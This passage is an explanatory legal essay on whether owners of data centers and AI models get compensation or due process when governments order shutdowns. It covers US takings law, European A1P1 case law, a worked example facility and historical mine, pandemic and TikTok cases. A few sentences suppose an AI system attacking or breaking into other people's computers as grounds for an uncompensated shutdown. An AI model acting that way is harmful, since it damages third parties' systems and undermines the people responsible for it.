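# Compensation and Due Process When a Government Orders a Data Center Shut Down

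## Shutdown orders and the property guarantees they meet

A shutdown order is a binding government instruction to stop a facility or an AI system from operating, whoever carries it out. Governments have long ordered mines, shops and power stations to close, and owners have long sued for compensation. Orders against AI raise the same dispute over newer property, namely AI models and data centers, the buildings full of computers on which they run. Governments are now debating such powers, and one government used its power in June 2026 against two models made by Anthropic.

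In the United States, the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution determines most of what an owner can demand. In most of Europe, the main guarantee is Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights (A1P1), which protects the peaceful enjoyment of possessions. Both allow a government to interfere with property, but only on certain terms.

### What an order can require, and who bears the loss

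The mildest order requires a developer to stop serving one model to customers, while every computer stays on. A broader one takes a whole building offline. The government can also shut a building down without the owner's cooperation, by telling the electricity company to cut the power or sending officials to remove the chips. Other orders would cover the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, so closing one building achieves little if the developer keeps a copy elsewhere. A government might therefore want every copy deleted, or want a copy for itself.

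The developer that trained a model, the operator that owns the building and the customers who use the service are often separate companies, and each kind of order harms them differently.

| The order | Developer | Facility operator | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop serving one model | Loses that model's sales, keeps the weights | Loses little if it can sell the computing to others | Must switch to another model |
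| Take the building offline | Loses what it ran there until it finds other computers | Loses all sales from the site, keeps building and chips | Lose service, even if their own work was harmless |
| Cut the power | Same | Same, though the order went to the electricity company | Same |
| Seize the hardware | Must find other computers | Loses the chips themselves | Lose service, perhaps also stored data |
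| Copy the weights | Keeps the model but no longer controls who has it | Loses nothing directly | Lose nothing directly |
| Delete the weights | Loses the model, if no copy survives | Loses the work of running it | Lose the model |

Customers have the weakest claim to compensation. In 1918 the US government requisitioned a steel company's entire output of plate for the year, and a buyer lost the benefit of a contract for some of that steel at a below-market price. The Supreme Court held in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) that the government owed the buyer nothing because it had frustrated the contract without taking it. A company that rents computing in a closed data center would probably also get nothing from the government and have to seek any compensation under its contract with the operator.

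It is uncertain which existing US statute could authorize such an order. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) surveyed the candidates in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization. The statute whose wording fits best is section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, which authorizes the seizure or shutdown of electronic "devices", possibly including servers, in a national emergency. They thought section 606(c) was unlikely to be used to oversee AI, and saw more promise in export controls and the Defense Production Act, which lets the president prioritize contracts and allocate resources for national defense. They declined to estimate how well any of these powers would hold up in court, since too much depends on how an agency used it.

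### The Fifth Amendment

Two clauses of the Fifth Amendment protect property. Under the due process clause, no person shall "be deprived of life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". Due process requires fair procedure, normally notice and a chance to answer, before or soon after the government deprives someone of property. Under the takings clause, private property shall not "be taken for public use, without just compensation".

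A taking is a government act that the Fifth Amendment treats as acquiring private property, so the government must pay the owner. Sometimes the government concedes this and starts proceedings to force a sale. After a shutdown it almost certainly would not, so the owner would have to bring what lawyers call an inverse condemnation claim and prove that a taking had happened. The outcome then depends heavily on whether the owner can show a physical taking or only a regulatory one.

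In a physical taking, the government occupies, seizes or uses property, or lets others do so. The size and duration of the intrusion hardly matter. *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (2023), a Congressional Research Service primer for members of Congress, gives two Supreme Court examples. In 1982 the Court found a taking in a law that made landlords accept cable-television equipment filling about one and a half cubic feet on each building. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) it found a taking in a state rule that let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. Seizing a data center's chips would clearly be a physical taking. Inspecting the site to check that the machines are off probably would not be, because the Court in *Cedar Point* distinguished ordinary health and safety inspections. An order that only requires the owner to switch off the machines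 leaves the owner in possession, which puts the case in the other category, regulatory takings.

A regulatory taking occurs when a rule leaves owners in possession of their property but restricts its use too severely. Under the police power, its general power to protect health, safety and order, a government can generally restrict harmful uses of property without paying. In 1962, for instance, the Supreme Court refused compensation to a company whose sand and gravel mine a town had in effect closed by ordinance. But since *Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Mahon* (1922) the Court has also held that a regulation that "goes too far" is a taking. Pennsylvania had barred coal mining that might make houses sink, and the Court thought that making the coal commercially impracticable to mine had much the same effect as destroying the owner's right to it. In 1987 the Court upheld a very similar law because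 the newer one identified important public interests. The Court has acknowledged that nobody has found a formula that cleanly separates the two outcomes.

Courts instead use the three-factor Penn Central test, from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York* (1978). New York had refused to let the railroad company build a 53-story office tower on top of Grand Central Terminal, which the city protected as a landmark. *When Property is Taken*, Justia's annotated text of the amendment, reproduces the Court's factors. They are the economic impact of the rule on the owner, the extent to which it has interfered with "distinct investment-backed expectations", and "the character of the governmental action". The expectations are what the owner could reasonably count on when investing. On the third factor, a physical invasion helps the owner, while a public program that spreads benefits and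 burdens across economic life helps the government. The railroad company lost. It could still earn a reasonable return from the station, its offices and its shops, and it could transfer its unused building rights to other sites.

Later courts have kept the *Penn Central* test but disagreed about what counts as the property. They compare what the owner has lost with what the owner still has, so that definition can decide the case. In *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017), the owners of two small adjoining lots wanted the Court to consider one lot alone, but the Court considered both together. A data-center operator would likewise want the court to consider only the closed building, while the government might point to everything the company runs nearby. Commentators often observe that owners tend to win under a flat rule and lose under *Penn Central*.

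One flat rule applies to regulations, the total-loss rule of *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). David Lucas had bought two beachfront lots to build houses on, the state then banned building there, and the trial court found the lots worthless. The Supreme Court held that a regulation that denies an owner all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, whatever public interest it serves. The Court reasoned that losing all use of land looks the same to the owner as having it seized. It allowed an exception where the ban does no more than a court could already have ordered under existing state property and nuisance law.

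A dispute over dangerous AI would center on that exception. Under *Lucas*, a government cannot avoid paying compensation just by calling a use harmful. An AI system that was breaking into strangers' computers might well be a nuisance that any court could stop, but the exception is much harder to apply to a system that experts think could become dangerous.

The rule is also narrow. *Lucas* concerned land, and the majority remarked that owners of movable goods should expect that new regulation might make those goods worthless. Chips are movable goods. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court refused to apply the rule to building bans around Lake Tahoe that had lasted 32 months in total, because land regains its value once a temporary ban ends. An owner who loses less than all of a property's value can still argue the *Penn Central* factors.

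An owner with a takings claim against the federal government usually sues for money after the shutdown. The Tucker Act waives the government's immunity from such suits and sends them, except for small sums, to the Court of Federal Claims. That court awards compensation but generally does not grant injunctions, according to the Congressional Research Service. The owner normally cannot use the takings clause to stop the order in another court either. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a dispute over pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that no injunction is available against a taking for public use that the law authorizes, as long as the owner can sue for compensation afterwards. In practice, the machines stay off during the case, and the owner has to cover the loss in the meantime.

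The owner can win just compensation, which is normally the market value of what the government took and does not cover the owner's wider business losses. The Court said in 1945 that the government "must pay him for what is taken, not more". It has made exceptions. When the government took over a laundry during the Second World War, the Court made it pay for the customers the business lost as a result (*Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States*, 1949). In that case, though, the government had seized the plant and was running it, rather than ordering it shut down.

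### Article 1 of Protocol 1

A1P1 binds most European states, inside and outside the European Union, and covers companies as well as people. It begins, "Every natural or legal person is entitled to the peaceful enjoyment of his possessions." Under the next sentence, "No one shall be deprived of his possessions except in the public interest", and only under conditions set by law and by the general principles of international law. A second paragraph preserves the state's right "to enforce such laws as it deems necessary to control the use of property" in the general interest, or to secure taxes and penalties. Unlike the Fifth Amendment, the article does not mention compensation. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has supplied the rules on compensation through its judgments.

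The European Court of Human Rights finds three rules in Article 1 of Protocol No. 1. The first sentence states a general principle, which covers whatever the other two rules miss. The second sentence covers deprivation, the loss of ownership or its equivalent, which is normally unlawful without reasonable payment. The second paragraph covers control of use, a restriction on how someone uses property, which can be lawful without payment. The *Guide on Article 1 of Protocol No. 1* (2025), written by the Court's registry and not binding on the judges, shows that the classification can be unintuitive. When the Greek navy built a base on private land without formally expropriating it, the Court still treated the owners as expropriated. But when Belgium compelled the slaughter of a company's cattle, which had brucellosis, the Court classed the loss as control of use and accepted that the state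 need not pay. Withdrawing a business licence also counts as control of use.

A judge usually asks first whether the applicant has a possession. Buildings, chips, intellectual property and business licences qualify, as does the established clientele of a professional practice. Future income qualifies only if the applicant has already earned it or has an enforceable claim to it. An operator's investors normally cannot sue in their own names, so the company has to.

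The judge then asks whether the state interfered, and under which of the rules. A shutdown order is plainly an interference. The order must next have a basis in law that is accessible, precise and foreseeable, and that protects against arbitrary use. That protection includes a reasonable opportunity for the owner to put its case to the authorities. If the order fails this test, the Court usually finds a violation without asking whether the burden was fair. Governments rarely fail the public interest requirement, because the Court accepts a legislature's judgment unless it is "manifestly without reasonable foundation".

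Most cases are decided on the last question, whether the public interest justifies the burden on the owner (the "fair balance"). The judges consider, among other things, whether a milder measure would have been enough, whether the owner could have known of the restriction when investing, and how long it lasted. Temporary measures are normally easier for the state to justify, but not always. In *Pendov v. Bulgaria* (2020), police kept a man's server for about seven and a half months while investigating other people. The Court found a violation, noting that the police could have copied the data and returned the server.

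The Court considers compensation at this stage. If it has classed the order as a deprivation, the state can justify paying nothing only in exceptional circumstances, whereas if it has classed the order as a control of use, the lack of compensation counts against the state but cannot create a violation on its own. The classification can therefore greatly affect how much the state must pay, even though the Court describes its criteria as the same in every case.

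### Authority, procedure and payment

When a government orders a shutdown, owners, officials and commentators tend to treat three questions as one: whether the law authorized the order, whether the procedure was fair, and whether payment is due. These questions have different answers and, in the United States, different remedies.

If no statute gave the agency the power to issue the order, a court can set it aside even if the agency offers compensation. If the agency had the power but gave no notice and heard nobody, the owner can win a proper hearing, after which the agency may lawfully issue the same order again. A claim for compensation assumes the order is valid. An owner can therefore lose on authority and procedure and still collect, because the takings clause requires payment for a taking even when the government acts properly. An owner who gets an unlawful order cancelled after two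 months, however, may recover nothing for those months. Article 1 of Protocol No. 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights (A1P1) covers all three questions, treating authority and the chance to be heard as part of lawfulness, and payment as part of fair balance. This makes a European claim simpler to frame, but an owner may win on procedure without the Court ever deciding whether a lawful order would have required payment.

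### The example facility

The data center and figures in this example are invented. One operator owns a 100-megawatt site. The building, with its power and cooling equipment, is worth $1.2 billion and has 20 years of use left. The chips are worth $3 billion and have five years left. The operator sells computing to 200 customers for $100 million a month, and saves $10 million a month in running costs when the machines are off. The government orders the site offline for 30 days or, in a variant of the example, permanently.

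The numbers are realistic in scale. The building costs $12 million a megawatt, roughly the usual construction cost of a large data center. If each chip draws two kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the site holds 50,000 chips, which cost $60,000 each with their servers. Sales of $100 million are then about $2.80 per chip per hour, within the range cloud companies have charged to rent out advanced AI chips. Running at full power for 30 days takes 72,000 megawatt-hours, or about $6 million of electricity at $80 a megawatt-hour, which leaves $4 million for maintenance and other costs that stop during a shutdown.

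The 30-day order costs the operator $90 million, the lost sales less the savings. About $55 million of that is a month's depreciation on the building and chips, which occurs whether or not they run. The loss is about 2 percent of the property's $4.2 billion value. In 1926 the Supreme Court upheld a zoning ordinance that the owner said had cut its land from $10,000 an acre to $2,500, although it decided that case under the due-process clause. A Penn Central claim over a 2 percent loss looks close to hopeless, and after *Tahoe-Sierra* the total-loss rule would not apply. Under A1P1 the order would count as a short-term control of use, so the operator's better argument would be that the order's legal basis was flawed or that the operator had no chance to object.

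The permanent order is a harder case. The operator gives up $90 million a month, or $5.4 billion undiscounted over the chips' five-year life, but it still owns assets that others might buy. If it may sell the chips and lease the building to a company that stores bank records, it can recover much of the $4.2 billion, and a court would again apply the Penn Central test. If the order also forbids any sale or other use, the building and its land might meet the total-loss rule, but the chips might not because they are movable goods. The operator would then have a weaker claim for the chips, which are the larger part of the investment. In Strasbourg, it would have to argue that the order amounted to expropriation in fact.

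If officials instead remove the chips and keep them, that is a physical taking, and the operator has a claim to the chips' market value, around $3 billion. It has this claim even though it loses the same sales as it would under a permanent order to switch off.

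## Gold mines closed and coal mines seized in the Second World War

US law treats seizing property very differently from ordering its owner to stop using it, and much of that difference goes back to two disputes about mines. During the Second World War, the government closed the country's larger gold mines and took over most of its coal mines. The gold companies could not mine for nearly 33 months and received no compensation. A small coal company in Tennessee, whose president kept running its mine during the seizure, received $2,241.26.

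### The order to stop mining gold

By early 1941 the United States was short of copper and of the machinery to mine it. Officials ranked mines by their use to the war effort and put gold at the bottom, so by March 1942 the gold companies could work only with the equipment they already had. Skilled miners also became scarce as the army drafted some and others left for better-paid industries. The War Production Board, which directed American industry during the war, came under pressure to close the gold mines in the hope that their miners would move to copper.

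On October 8, 1942, the Board issued Limitation Order L-208. It gave operators of "nonessential" gold mines seven days to stop breaking new ore and 60 days to stop all work except the upkeep needed to keep the workings safe. Willful violation was a crime. The order exempted small mines, and an operator facing exceptional hardship could appeal to the Board by letter. No official occupied a mine. The Board never made anyone sell machinery, though from November 1942 owners needed its permission to sell certain types. The Board revoked the order on June 30, 1945.

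The Court of Claims, which then heard money claims against the federal government, threw out the first gold-mine owner's lawsuit in 1950. Two years later it let another company's suit proceed because the company had explained in detail why it thought the closure order had no rational connection with the war. Congress then gave the remaining owners an extra year to sue. In *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States* (1956), the court held that the government owed six companies compensation. Three others lost because they could not show that they had the supplies to keep mining if there had been no order. A data-center operator could fail in the same way if its site was still waiting for a grid connection when a shutdown order came. The government estimated its potential liability at $30 million to $60 million.

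The Supreme Court reversed in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). Justice Harold Burton, writing for the majority, began by noting that the government had not occupied or used the mines and had no need for them or the gold. It only wanted them to stop using equipment and labor that other mines needed. A ban on using the scarce equipment would also have closed the mines, and Burton saw no reason why wording the ban as a closure should make it a taking. Chief Judge Marvin Jones had made a similar point in his dissent in the Court of Claims. He conceded that the Board had no statutory power to order a closure, but thought its valid limits on materials would have shut the mines anyway.

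The owners also argued that the order was arbitrary, since few gold miners had gone to the copper mines. Burton admitted that the number was "disappointingly small" but found that officials had considered the matter carefully. He added in a footnote that the ordinary remedy for arbitrary action is an injunction rather than compensation, and cited the 1952 ruling against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. He also wrote that losing the most profitable use of property does not by itself entitle an owner to payment, and that the Court had been especially reluctant to require payment in wartime. Temporary economic restrictions, he wrote, were insignificant beside the uncompensated loss of life that war demands.

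An agency that closed a data center in peacetime could not rely on that last argument, which depends on the war. The point about possession also applies in peacetime, and later courts have kept it.

### Harlan's dissent

Justices Felix Frankfurter and John Marshall Harlan dissented. Frankfurter wanted the lower court to decide first whether Congress had also meant to create a right to payment when it extended the time to sue. Harlan addressed the constitutional question, and his opinion remains the best statement of the owners' case.

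Harlan began with the order's purpose. The Court of Claims had found that the main reason for L-208 was to free miners for other work, and it had struck out a proposed finding that the order also served to save materials. The government admitted that it had no legal power to order civilians from one job to another, so on Harlan's reading it had shut down the owners' property to move the miners indirectly.

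He then found that the owners had nothing left they could use, since a gold mine is good only for mining gold. L-208 was the only order of the war that required a lawful, productive industry to shut down at severe cost. The price and rent controls the government relied on had spread their burden across the whole country and let businesses keep trading. Wartime prohibition had given liquor sellers more than seven months to dispose of their stock, and it rested on Congress's judgment that drinking harmed the war effort, whereas Congress had made no such finding about gold.

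Harlan thought the government would plainly have owed compensation if it had taken possession of the mines and left them idle until the war ended. The owners would have lost exactly what they lost under L-208, and the government would have gained exactly what it did gain, which was idle mines and miners with no reason to stay. He thought it absurd that payment should depend on whether an official had planted an American flag on the premises.

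The majority did not answer this. It repeated that the government had not taken possession, which is the fact whose importance Harlan was questioning.

### The coal mine the government ran

The flag in Harlan's argument comes from the government's seizure of coal mines in 1943. On May 1 of that year, President Roosevelt directed the secretary of the interior to take possession of coal mines and operate them, to avert a national strike. The government had mine officials agree to act as its agents, required every mine to fly the U.S. flag, and put up placards reading "United States Property". The Pewee Coal Company, whose mine the government held until October 12, sued for its losses during that time.

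In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), all nine justices of the Supreme Court agreed that the seizure was a taking, but they disagreed about compensation. The company had lost $36,128.96 while the government held the mine. The Court of Claims had awarded only $2,241.26, the part it traced to the government's own decisions, mainly extra payments to workers after a War Labor Board ruling. The company did not appeal the denial of the rest, so the justices considered only the smaller sum.

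Four justices, led by Hugo Black, reasoned that whoever runs a business takes its profits and bears its losses, so the government was liable in principle for operating losses even if it had run the mine better than the company would have. Four others would have awarded nothing, because nobody had shown that the company could have reopened without making the same concessions to its workers. Justice Stanley Reed cast the deciding vote. He rejected Black's principle, since it would make the government pay for the ordinary losses of every failing railroad it took over in an emergency, and held that owners should recover what the seizure itself cost them. He accepted that the $2,241.26 fell within that rule. The company therefore kept its award, but no majority agreed on how to calculate it.

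Black noted that fair compensation for a temporary seizure is ordinarily the value of using the property, in effect its rent, but Pewee had neither claimed nor proved that value. The company later sued over three more seizures between 1943 and 1947, and in a second *Pewee Coal Co. v. United States* (1958), the Court of Claims treated market rent as the normal measure. But it found that nobody would have rented this mine for a few months, because the workers were on strike, the mine had lost money every year since it opened, and any subletting needed the consent of two landlords. The court instead awarded the extra costs the government had imposed, which were $4,145.48 against losses of $71,740.30. Pewee recovered about 6 percent of its losses in each case.

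### When the owner's loss is the same

If compensation is meant to make up for loss, the courts paid the wrong owner. Pewee was losing money before the government arrived, and the seizure ended a strike that would otherwise have kept the mine shut. The gold companies lost their entire business. Any good reason for paying Pewee and not the gold companies must concern something other than the size of the loss.

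The usual reason for compensating the coal mine owners but not the gold mine owners is that the government should pay for what it acquires. When it ran the coal mines, it got coal and took on the position of a business owner. When it closed the gold mines, it got nothing it could use or sell. This reasoning explains why an owner can recover after a seizure that did little damage. It fits less well with how courts set the amount, because, as Reed pointed out, just compensation measures the owner's loss and not the government's gain. Harlan's hypothetical exploits this difference between the test for whether the government pays and the measure of how much. An idle mine is worth no more to the government in its own hands than in private hands, but the owner would have been paid only if the government had taken possession.

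A second, practical defense comes from *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), in which the Supreme Court observed that physical appropriations are rare and easy to identify, whereas regulations affect the value of nearly everyone's property. If each such regulation were a taking, governing would become "a luxury few governments could afford". This is a strong argument against paying for small losses, but a much weaker one against paying for losses from an order like L-208, which was as easy to identify as any seizure and applied to one industry.

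The law also gives the government a financial incentive to close a data center rather than run it, even though closing it wastes more of the property's value. Closing the example facility for a month destroys $90 million of useful computing and probably costs the government nothing. Running it for the same month keeps the customers served but would cost the government a month's rent.

Orders against dangerous AI are, however, an easier case for the government than gold mining was. The government closed the gold mines to free resources for other people, though nobody thought the mines were hazardous. That is close to making a few companies pay for a public program. A system that is attacking other people's computers is itself causing harm, and governments have long used the police power to stop harmful uses of property without payment. A closer modern parallel to L-208 would be an order that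 turned data centers off during an electricity shortage so that hospitals or factories could have the power. *Central Eureka* favors the government there as well, but Harlan's objections apply fully.

An order that freezes property for possible government acquisition falls between the two cases. In refusing to rehear the gold miners' claims, the Court of Claims recalled an earlier dispute in which the government froze stocks of silk in their owners' hands until it was ready to requisition them. The court had held that the freeze was a taking, even though the silk had not moved. An order telling a data center operator to keep its chips on site until officials decided whether to buy them would be closer to the silk freeze than to the gold mine closures.

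Both mining cases are still good law. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court cited *Pewee* as an example of a physical taking and *Central Eureka* as an ordinary restriction on use, to which the *Penn Central* test applies.

### Bans that end

L-208 lasted slightly longer than the 32 months of building bans at Lake Tahoe. The landowners in *Tahoe-Sierra* asked the Court to treat those 32 months as a separate piece of property, all of which the government had taken. Justice John Paul Stevens replied for the majority that this defined the property by the very rule under challenge, and that by the same logic any delay in granting a permit would be a total loss of the days it lasted. He also worried that if governments had to pay for every pause, planners would rush their decisions or stop using pauses.

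Under the Court's ruling, a temporary ban can be a taking that requires compensation, but it isn't always one. Stevens wrote that a ban of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism". The landowners lost partly because they had chosen to give up any claim under the *Penn Central* test.

Chief Justice William Rehnquist continued Harlan's argument in his dissent. He reasoned that the government could have rented the land for the period and left it empty, which would have left the owners no worse off than the ban did, but it would have owed them rent. He also doubted that anyone could sort temporary bans from permanent ones, since the supposedly permanent ban in *Lucas* had lasted less than two years, while by his count the Tahoe owners could not build for almost six.

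Part of Stevens's reasoning fails for a data center, because he relied on land recovering its value as soon as a ban ends, and chips do not recover theirs. The example facility's chips have a useful life of 60 months, so a 32-month order would permanently use up 53 percent of it. The total-loss rule would probably still not help the operator, because the chips would keep some value. But under *Penn Central* the operator could argue that a temporary order against its chips is partly a permanent one.

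### Pandemic closures

The largest test of these rules came in 2020, when states and cities closed businesses to slow the spread of COVID-19. Owners across the country sued for takings, and nearly all of them lost. That March, Pennsylvania's governor closed the premises of every business he did not class as life-sustaining. A group that included a golf course and a real-estate agent went straight to the state's Supreme Court, which ruled against them in April (*Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf*). The court relied on *Tahoe-Sierra*, reasoning that the closure was temporary and that protecting public health is a classic use of the police power. The US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected the takings claim of a tanning salon that a Mississippi city had closed for seven weeks (*Golden Glow Tanning Salon v. City of Columbus*).

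An official who wanted to close a data center for a month would cite these rulings first, and they would probably suffice for an order that short. They are less useful for an order aimed at one company. The pandemic closures covered thousands of businesses, and the owners, like everyone else, got some protection from the disease in return. A single operator that must close while its competitors take its customers can argue that it alone is paying for everyone's safety, which was Harlan's complaint about the price-control cases.

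### The TikTok claim

In April 2024 Congress gave ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, a choice between selling the app to an owner outside China's control and losing access to the US market. TikTok sued, mainly on free-speech grounds, but also claimed a taking. It argued that a sale on those terms was impossible, so the law would destroy the US business.

The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the takings claim in December 2024 (*TikTok Inc. v. Garland*). It reasoned that the law had not wiped out the property's value because ByteDance could still sell the global business or the American part of it. The court attributed much of the difficulty of a sale to Chinese export rules rather than to the statute. The Supreme Court upheld the law against a free-speech challenge in January 2025 and did not decide the takings claim. The appeals court's reasoning would help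 the government in any AI case where the developer or operator may still sell, even at a bad price.

The appeals court did not have to settle the harder question of what a technology company can reasonably expect. The government can argue that the United States has restricted exports of software and advanced technology on national-security grounds for decades, and that in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court thought a company in an industry under long public scrutiny had little basis for expecting to escape new rules. It can add that by 2026 no one building a large AI facility could claim not to know that governments were discussing shutdowns. But taken that far, the argument would let a government remove its duty to pay simply by talking about regulation in advance. *Tahoe-Sierra* quotes with approval Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's view that the timing of a rule matters but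 does not decide the case. An operator that built in 2022 would have a better claim than one that broke ground last month.

### Inspectors on site

A government might want to put its own people inside a data center instead of closing it, and *Cedar Point* makes the law less favorable to a government that does. The case was about union organizers, but Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the rule broadly. Under it, a regulation that gives outsiders a right to enter private property appropriates the owner's right to keep people out, and so is a physical taking. How long the access lasts affects only the amount of compensation due. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, objected that the passage of *Tahoe-Sierra* on which Roberts relied was about governments that actually take land.

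Justice Stephen Breyer warned in dissent that the rule threatened ordinary inspections, with examples ranging from food checks to preschool licensing, according to Lewis & Clark Law School's Environmental, Natural Resources, & Energy Law Blog. The majority replied with three exceptions. Courts treat isolated intrusions without a granted right of access as torts rather than takings. Entry under a long-standing legal privilege, which limits every owner's title, is not a taking. And a government may require access as a condition of a permit or license.

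That third exception matters most for AI. If the law requires a license to run a large data center, the government can make admitting inspectors a condition of the license. Without a licensing system, it cannot impose that condition, and an inspector who stays in the building every day for a year begins to resemble the union organizers. Monitoring equipment raises the same problem. In the 1982 cable-television case, the Court suggested that a law requiring landlords to install equipment they would own themselves might raise a different question, so ordering the operator to install its own monitors is legally safer than putting government devices on its racks.

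The operator could claim the value of the access, which would usually be small. For a few inspectors, it is roughly the rent on some office space, but it could be far more if the access exposed trade secrets.

### What the example facility could recover

Each row of the table applies these rules to the 100-megawatt site, whose building and chips are together worth $4.2 billion. The loss estimates are rough because they count $90 million for each month of closure and ignore the time value of money.

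| Order | Operator's loss | Type of claim | Probable payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off for 30 days | $90 million, 2.1% of value | Regulatory | Nothing |
| Government runs the site for 30 days | $90 million | Physical | $70–90 million |
| Off for 12 months | $1.1 billion, 26% | Regulatory | Probably nothing |
| Off for 32 months | $2.9 billion, 69% | Regulatory | Uncertain, probably nothing |
| Off permanently, sale allowed | About $1 billion if a sale brings 75% of value | Regulatory | Probably nothing |
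| Off permanently, no sale or other use | $4.2 billion | Total loss for the building, *Penn Central* for the chips | Perhaps $1.2 billion, possibly more |

Under the 30-day order, the operator loses one month of the chips' 60-month life, or 1.7 percent. It can reach a large percentage only by claiming that the government took 100 percent of that month, which is the argument Stevens rejected.

If the government ran the site itself, it would owe a month's rent. A tenant that collected $100 million in sales and paid $10 million in running costs could offer at most $90 million, and would want to keep something for its own risk, so $70 million is a plausible lower figure. The operator could prove the value much more easily than Pewee could, because customers rent chips by the hour at market prices. But if the facility could not have operated anyway, for instance because a court had already ordered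 its machines off, the government would rely on the second *Pewee* case to argue that nobody would have rented it.

How officials enforce the order could move a case from the first row to the second. If they lock the doors, keep the staff out and hold the keys for 30 days, they have done almost exactly what Harlan described, and the operator would call it a physical taking. The government would reply that sealing dangerous premises is law enforcement, an argument courts often accept when police seize property as evidence. Officials would avoid this dispute by sending the order in a letter instead of sealing the building.

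Owners subject to the longer closures lose heavily and still usually fail to win compensation. In 1915 the Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ordinance that closed a brickyard, although the owner said it cut his land's value from $800,000 to $60,000. The doctrine of regulatory takings did not yet exist, but the modern threshold is not much lower. The Court of Federal Claims noted in *Walcek v. United States* (2001) that successful claims had generally involved losses well above 85 percent. A 32-month closure costs the example operator 69 percent.

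A permanent order that allows a sale falls well short of a total loss. If the order forbids any sale or other use, the operator could receive $1.2 billion for the building under the total-loss rule, unless background nuisance law already barred the use. The operator's best argument for the chips is that the court should consider them separately, as a $3 billion asset that has lost all its value. The government would cite *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), in which the Supreme Court found that a ban on selling eagle feathers was not a taking because the owners could still keep them or give them away, but that reasoning is less persuasive for chips that nobody may switch on.

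Even if the operator won completely, a court would award at most about $4.2 billion, the market value today. That figure is the $5.4 billion the operator expected to earn over five years plus the building's remaining worth, both discounted at roughly 15 percent a year for risk and delay.

### Why the 200 customers would probably recover nothing

Each customer spends $500,000 a month at the site on average, and some will have signed long contracts at good prices. The buyer in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) was in the same position. It had a contract for cheap steel, and the government requisitioned the mill's output before the first delivery. The Supreme Court accepted that a contract right is property and that the government must pay if it takes one. But it held that the government had taken only the steel, which made the contract impossible to perform, and that the law gives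 no remedy for that kind of loss.

The rule applies to the customers whether the government closes the site or runs it. The buyer in *Omnia* lost even though the government had made a requisition. Without the rule, the government would owe money to everyone downstream of a closure, including the customers' own customers.

Customers could avoid the rule in a few situations. A year after *Omnia*, the Supreme Court awarded compensation to a company that had ordered a ship, which the government expropriated before it was finished. The government had taken the buyer's place and kept the benefit of its early payments and low price. A data center customer would have a similar claim if officials took over its prepaid block of computing and used it on the customer's terms. A customer that leases a room in the building also has a stronger claim than one that buys computing as a service, because a lease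 is itself property, and Pewee recovered as a tenant. A customer would also have a stronger claim if the government seized machines that the customer owned and kept in the building.

The rest would have to rely on their contracts, which commonly excuse an operator from providing service when a government order makes it impossible. Most customers could therefore stop paying, and perhaps recover advance payments, but could not claim the cost of finding another supplier.

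## Orders challenged as beyond the law: the eviction moratorium and offshore wind

The gold and coal companies sued for money after the wartime orders took effect, but an owner who thinks a shutdown order has no legal basis can also ask a judge to stop it. For most of the twentieth century that was the only useful remedy, because the government owed no compensation for what its officials did without legal authority. In 2024 a federal appeals court loosened that rule for landlords whom the government had barred from evicting tenants. A year later the government began ordering offshore wind farms to stop construction, and the developers who sued asked for injunctions.

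### The steel mills

In April 1952 the country's steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman believed a stoppage would endanger national defense during the Korean War, so on April 8 he ordered the secretary of commerce to seize and run most of the steel mills. The companies sued, and on April 30 a district judge enjoined the seizure. The appeals court suspended the injunction the same day, so the seizure remained in effect until the Supreme Court ruled. On June 2, 55 days after Truman's order, the Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

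Truman had not relied on a specific statute. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. In 1947 Congress had considered seizure as a way of settling labor disputes and rejected it. The other five justices in the majority each wrote separately, and only Black and William Douglas insisted that a president always needs specific authority to seize property, according to Louis Fisher's encyclopedia entry on *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The case therefore helps an owner most when Congress has already refused the power that the president claims.

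The government also argued that the companies did not need an injunction because they could sue for compensation later. The Court answered that its earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover for property that officials had taken unlawfully, and that the losses would be hard to measure. This doubt about compensation helped the companies get the seizure stopped.

### Why an unauthorized act was not a taking

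The doubt came from two older cases. In *Hooe v. United States* (1910), a federal agency rented all of a building except the basement, then used the basement too. The owners wanted $6,000 a year for the whole building. Congress appropriated $4,500 as full payment, and the owners sued for the difference and lost. The Court reasoned that the takings clause binds the government, and that an official who acts without authority from Congress is not acting as the government. In 1920 the Court applied the rule to an army general who had occupied a company's land for a military post. Congress had given the power to take land only to the secretary of war, so the government owed nothing for the general's occupation before the secretary approved it.

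The rule protects Congress's control over spending, because without it any official could commit public money by breaking the law. The rule was less harsh on owners when they could sue the officials personally, as the English writer John Entick did after the king's messengers searched his house in the 1760s. Federal employees are now immune from most such suits over their work, and the government has not agreed to be sued for damages over policy decisions. An injunction can stop an unlawful order, but it does not repay what the owner has already lost.

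### The eviction moratorium

On September 4, 2020, the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) barred landlords nationwide from evicting tenants who had stopped paying rent because of hardship. It reasoned that evicted people would crowd into shared housing and spread COVID-19. Tenants still owed the rent. Congress extended the order by one month, and the CDC then extended it several more times.

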